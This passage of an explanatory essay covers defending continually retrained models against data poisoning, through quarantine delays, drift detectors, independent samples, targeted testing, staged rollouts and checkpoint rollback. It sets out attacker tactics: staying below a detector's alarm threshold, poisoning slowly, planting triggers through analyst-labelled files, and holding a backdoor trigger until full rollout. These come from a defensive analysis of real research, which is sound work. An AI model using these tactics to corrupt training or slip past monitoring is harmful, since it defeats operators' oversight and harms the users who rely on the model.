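Quarantine holds new data back for a while, like the 24-hour delay that Kloft and Laskov suggested, so the operator has time to discover bad data before the model learns from it. The shop may cancel fraudulent purchases, moderators may undo edits, and staff may notice a spike in volume. The delay alone doesn't weaken a burst. If the ratings site waited seven days, it would also hold back the honest ratings from those days, and the fakes would take the same 22% of the weight a week later. An attacker who knows the length of the wait can start earlier, so quarantine helps most when bad data tends to be exposed quickly.

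A slow attack is harder for the operator to notice in any one week. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* predicts that attackers will add poison in stages so that a model shifts gradually without anyone detecting it. If an operator identifies a malicious account after three months, a one-week quarantine will have kept out only the account's last week of data.

### Poison that looks like a changing world

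All of these rules slow the response to a burst, whether it is poison or real news. An operator might hope to use a slow rule normally and switch to a fast one when a drift detector finds that the data has changed.

A typical detector compares a model's recent errors with its earlier ones. Suppose a spam filter normally makes 50 errors per 1,000 messages. That number would vary by about seven either way by chance, so the operator might set the alarm at 71 errors, which is three times that variation above normal. Many detectors have two levels. At a warning, the system starts saving recent examples. At a full alarm, it discards the old model and trains a replacement on only the saved examples.

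An attacker who can supply labels can trigger the detector's alarm, because the detector counts an error when the filter classifies a message correctly but the attacker gives it the wrong label. In this example, about 21 false labels per 1,000 messages would be enough. The new model would then learn from the saved data, including any poison in it. An attacker who stayed at 15 false labels per 1,000 would usually avoid an alarm.

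*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes other ways to exploit a detector. Poisoned data that contradicts a real change can stop a model from adapting to it. Fake novel examples can also waste the time of the experts who label unusual examples, even if the experts recognise them as fake.

They tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams of one million to 9.6 million examples. In one set of tests, they randomly mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial examples, each block forming a coherent false pattern. A hundred blocks make 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of the original stream. The blocks did more damage than the scattered false labels, and the classifier ended up doing worse than guessing with every standard detector. This suggests that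 concentrated poison is especially dangerous to a system that adapts when it detects drift. But the blocks also differed from the scattered poison in content, so the tests don't isolate the effect of timing.

Korycki and Krawczyk also built a more robust detector. A small neural network learns to compress and reconstruct recent data, and a change in the trend of its reconstruction errors suggests drift. To protect it from poisoning, they reduced the effect of extreme examples on its training, which helped most against scattered false labels, and switched off inputs that look like noise, which helped most against the blocks. The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both sets of tests. The size of its lead is hard to interpret, since the paper defines the robustness score as a loss but treats higher values as better. The tests also didn't use poison designed to fool this detector.

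*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that common detectors which compare two windows of data can miss some kinds of real drift completely, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed. If data alternates in step with the length of the windows, both always contain the same mixture, and the comparison finds no difference. Tests on artificial streams matched the theory with one exception. Combining detectors with different windows helps because a change then has to go undetected by all of them. The paper also notes that such hidden changes may be numerically unstable.

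An alarm does not show that an attack is under way, either. *Online AutoML* (2026) studied poisoning of models that monitor networks of connected devices. The drift detector's alarms rarely coincided with the poison and showed no clear overlap with flipped labels. A more basic problem, according to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), is that most detectors treat drift as independent of the model in use, while an attacker chooses changes for their effect on that model.

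Attackers can also use the detector to get poison into the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system that retrains on the files its detector rates most unusual. The attacker submits harmless but unusual-looking files that contain a trigger. Analysts correctly label them harmless, and the system learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. On one dataset, 100 such files caused the malware classifier to miss between 87% and 100% of malicious files carrying the trigger.

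To succeed fully, those malicious files also had to avoid ranking among the most unusual files, which analysts would inspect. By this measure, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. After training on many similar poisoned files, one kind of detector learned to tell them apart from ordinary harmless files, so anything carrying the trigger stood out. The experiment favoured the attacker, because Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added in retraining was poisoned.

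### What an independent sample adds

To tell whether a change is real, an operator needs some evidence that the attacker couldn't have influenced, because the size and speed of the change aren't enough. When the ratings site's average falls from 4.5 to 3.7, staff could ask 50 recent buyers to rate the product. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, the average of 50 will usually be within about 0.3 stars of the true average, which is accurate enough to distinguish a real fall to 3.7 from no change.

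The staff would have to pick those people from records that are harder to fake, such as payments and deliveries, rather than at random from the day's ratings, because three-quarters of those ratings are fake. The sample also has to be recent, because last month's buyers can't say whether a faulty batch arrived this week.

This lets the operator keep a slow learning rule most of the time and speed it up when the sample confirms a change. It works well for broad questions, like whether a product has got worse. It's much weaker against a narrow attack, because 50 ordinary messages probably include none of the kind the attacker targeted.

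### Why a general test misses a narrow change

The same problem affects the tests that an operator runs before releasing a new version, as Cursor does in each training cycle. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model normally answers 60% correctly. If an attack changes the model's answers on a subject that makes up one in 10,000 questions, the benchmark has about a 10% chance of including a question on that subject. One wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, while a different random set of questions would typically change it by about 1.5 points. The general test in *LLM Hypnosis* also did not detect the poisoning.

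The operator could use a larger random test, but it would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected question. Even that many wouldn't help against a backdoor, because random questions almost never contain the trigger.

It makes more sense to test the subjects where an attacker has something to gain. A shop might check its most heavily promoted products, and a coding company might check whether new code has known security flaws. The operator can also give the old and new versions the same inputs and review every changed answer, rather than just comparing overall scores. If 20 answers out of 1,000 changed and 15 of them concern one company, that deserves attention even if the score stayed the same. This comparison still works only if the test includes some questions about the affected subject.

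### Releasing a version gradually

A gradual rollout gives the new version to a small share of users first, perhaps 1%, while everyone else keeps the old one. If the update is badly damaged, it reaches fewer people before the operator stops it.

The users who keep the old version also serve as a comparison group. If complaints rise equally in both groups, something has probably changed in the world. If they rise only among users of the new version, the update is the likely cause. Watching one version over time can't distinguish a bad update from ordinary drift in this way.

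A gradual rollout catches only harm that people notice during the trial. If the new version handles 50,000 requests in that time and an attack affects one in 10,000, about five users would get a bad answer, and perhaps none would realise it. An attacker with a backdoor can also wait to use the trigger until everyone has the new version. A longer trial would catch more problems, but the model might be out of date by the time it finished. A gradual rollout would still inconvenience an attacker who needs a result on a fixed date, because most people might still have the old version that day.

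### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

When a problem reaches users, the quickest remedy is to restore a checkpoint from before the attack. OpenAI did something similar when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o. A rollback removes the damage from the deployed weights, but the poisoned data may still be in the training set.

Suppose a model retrains every day on the last 30 days of data. Poison arrives from March 1 to March 3, and the operator discovers the damage on March 10 and restores the version from February 28. If the system retrains as usual the next day, its window still includes all three poisoned days, and the damage returns. Daily retraining would keep bringing it back until April 2, when the last poisoned day leaves the window. The operator has to find and exclude the poison before training again, ideally using provenance records.

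Other parts of the system can also reintroduce the poison. A replay memory may have stored some of it, and a filter's definition of normal data may be based on it. In a recommender, the genuine clicks that the attack attracted may also remain.

Restoring the old version also discards what the model has learned from honest data since then. In the March example, that is ten days of learning, which the operator can recover by retraining on the cleaned data. Temporal aggregation makes this easier because each month has its own model. If no other model used the poisoned month's data, the operator can remove that month's model, keep the other 11 votes and train a replacement later.

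A slow attack is much harder to reverse. If poison has been arriving for a year, the last clean checkpoint is a year old, and a model that needs recent data may perform worse after rolling back than it did while poisoned.
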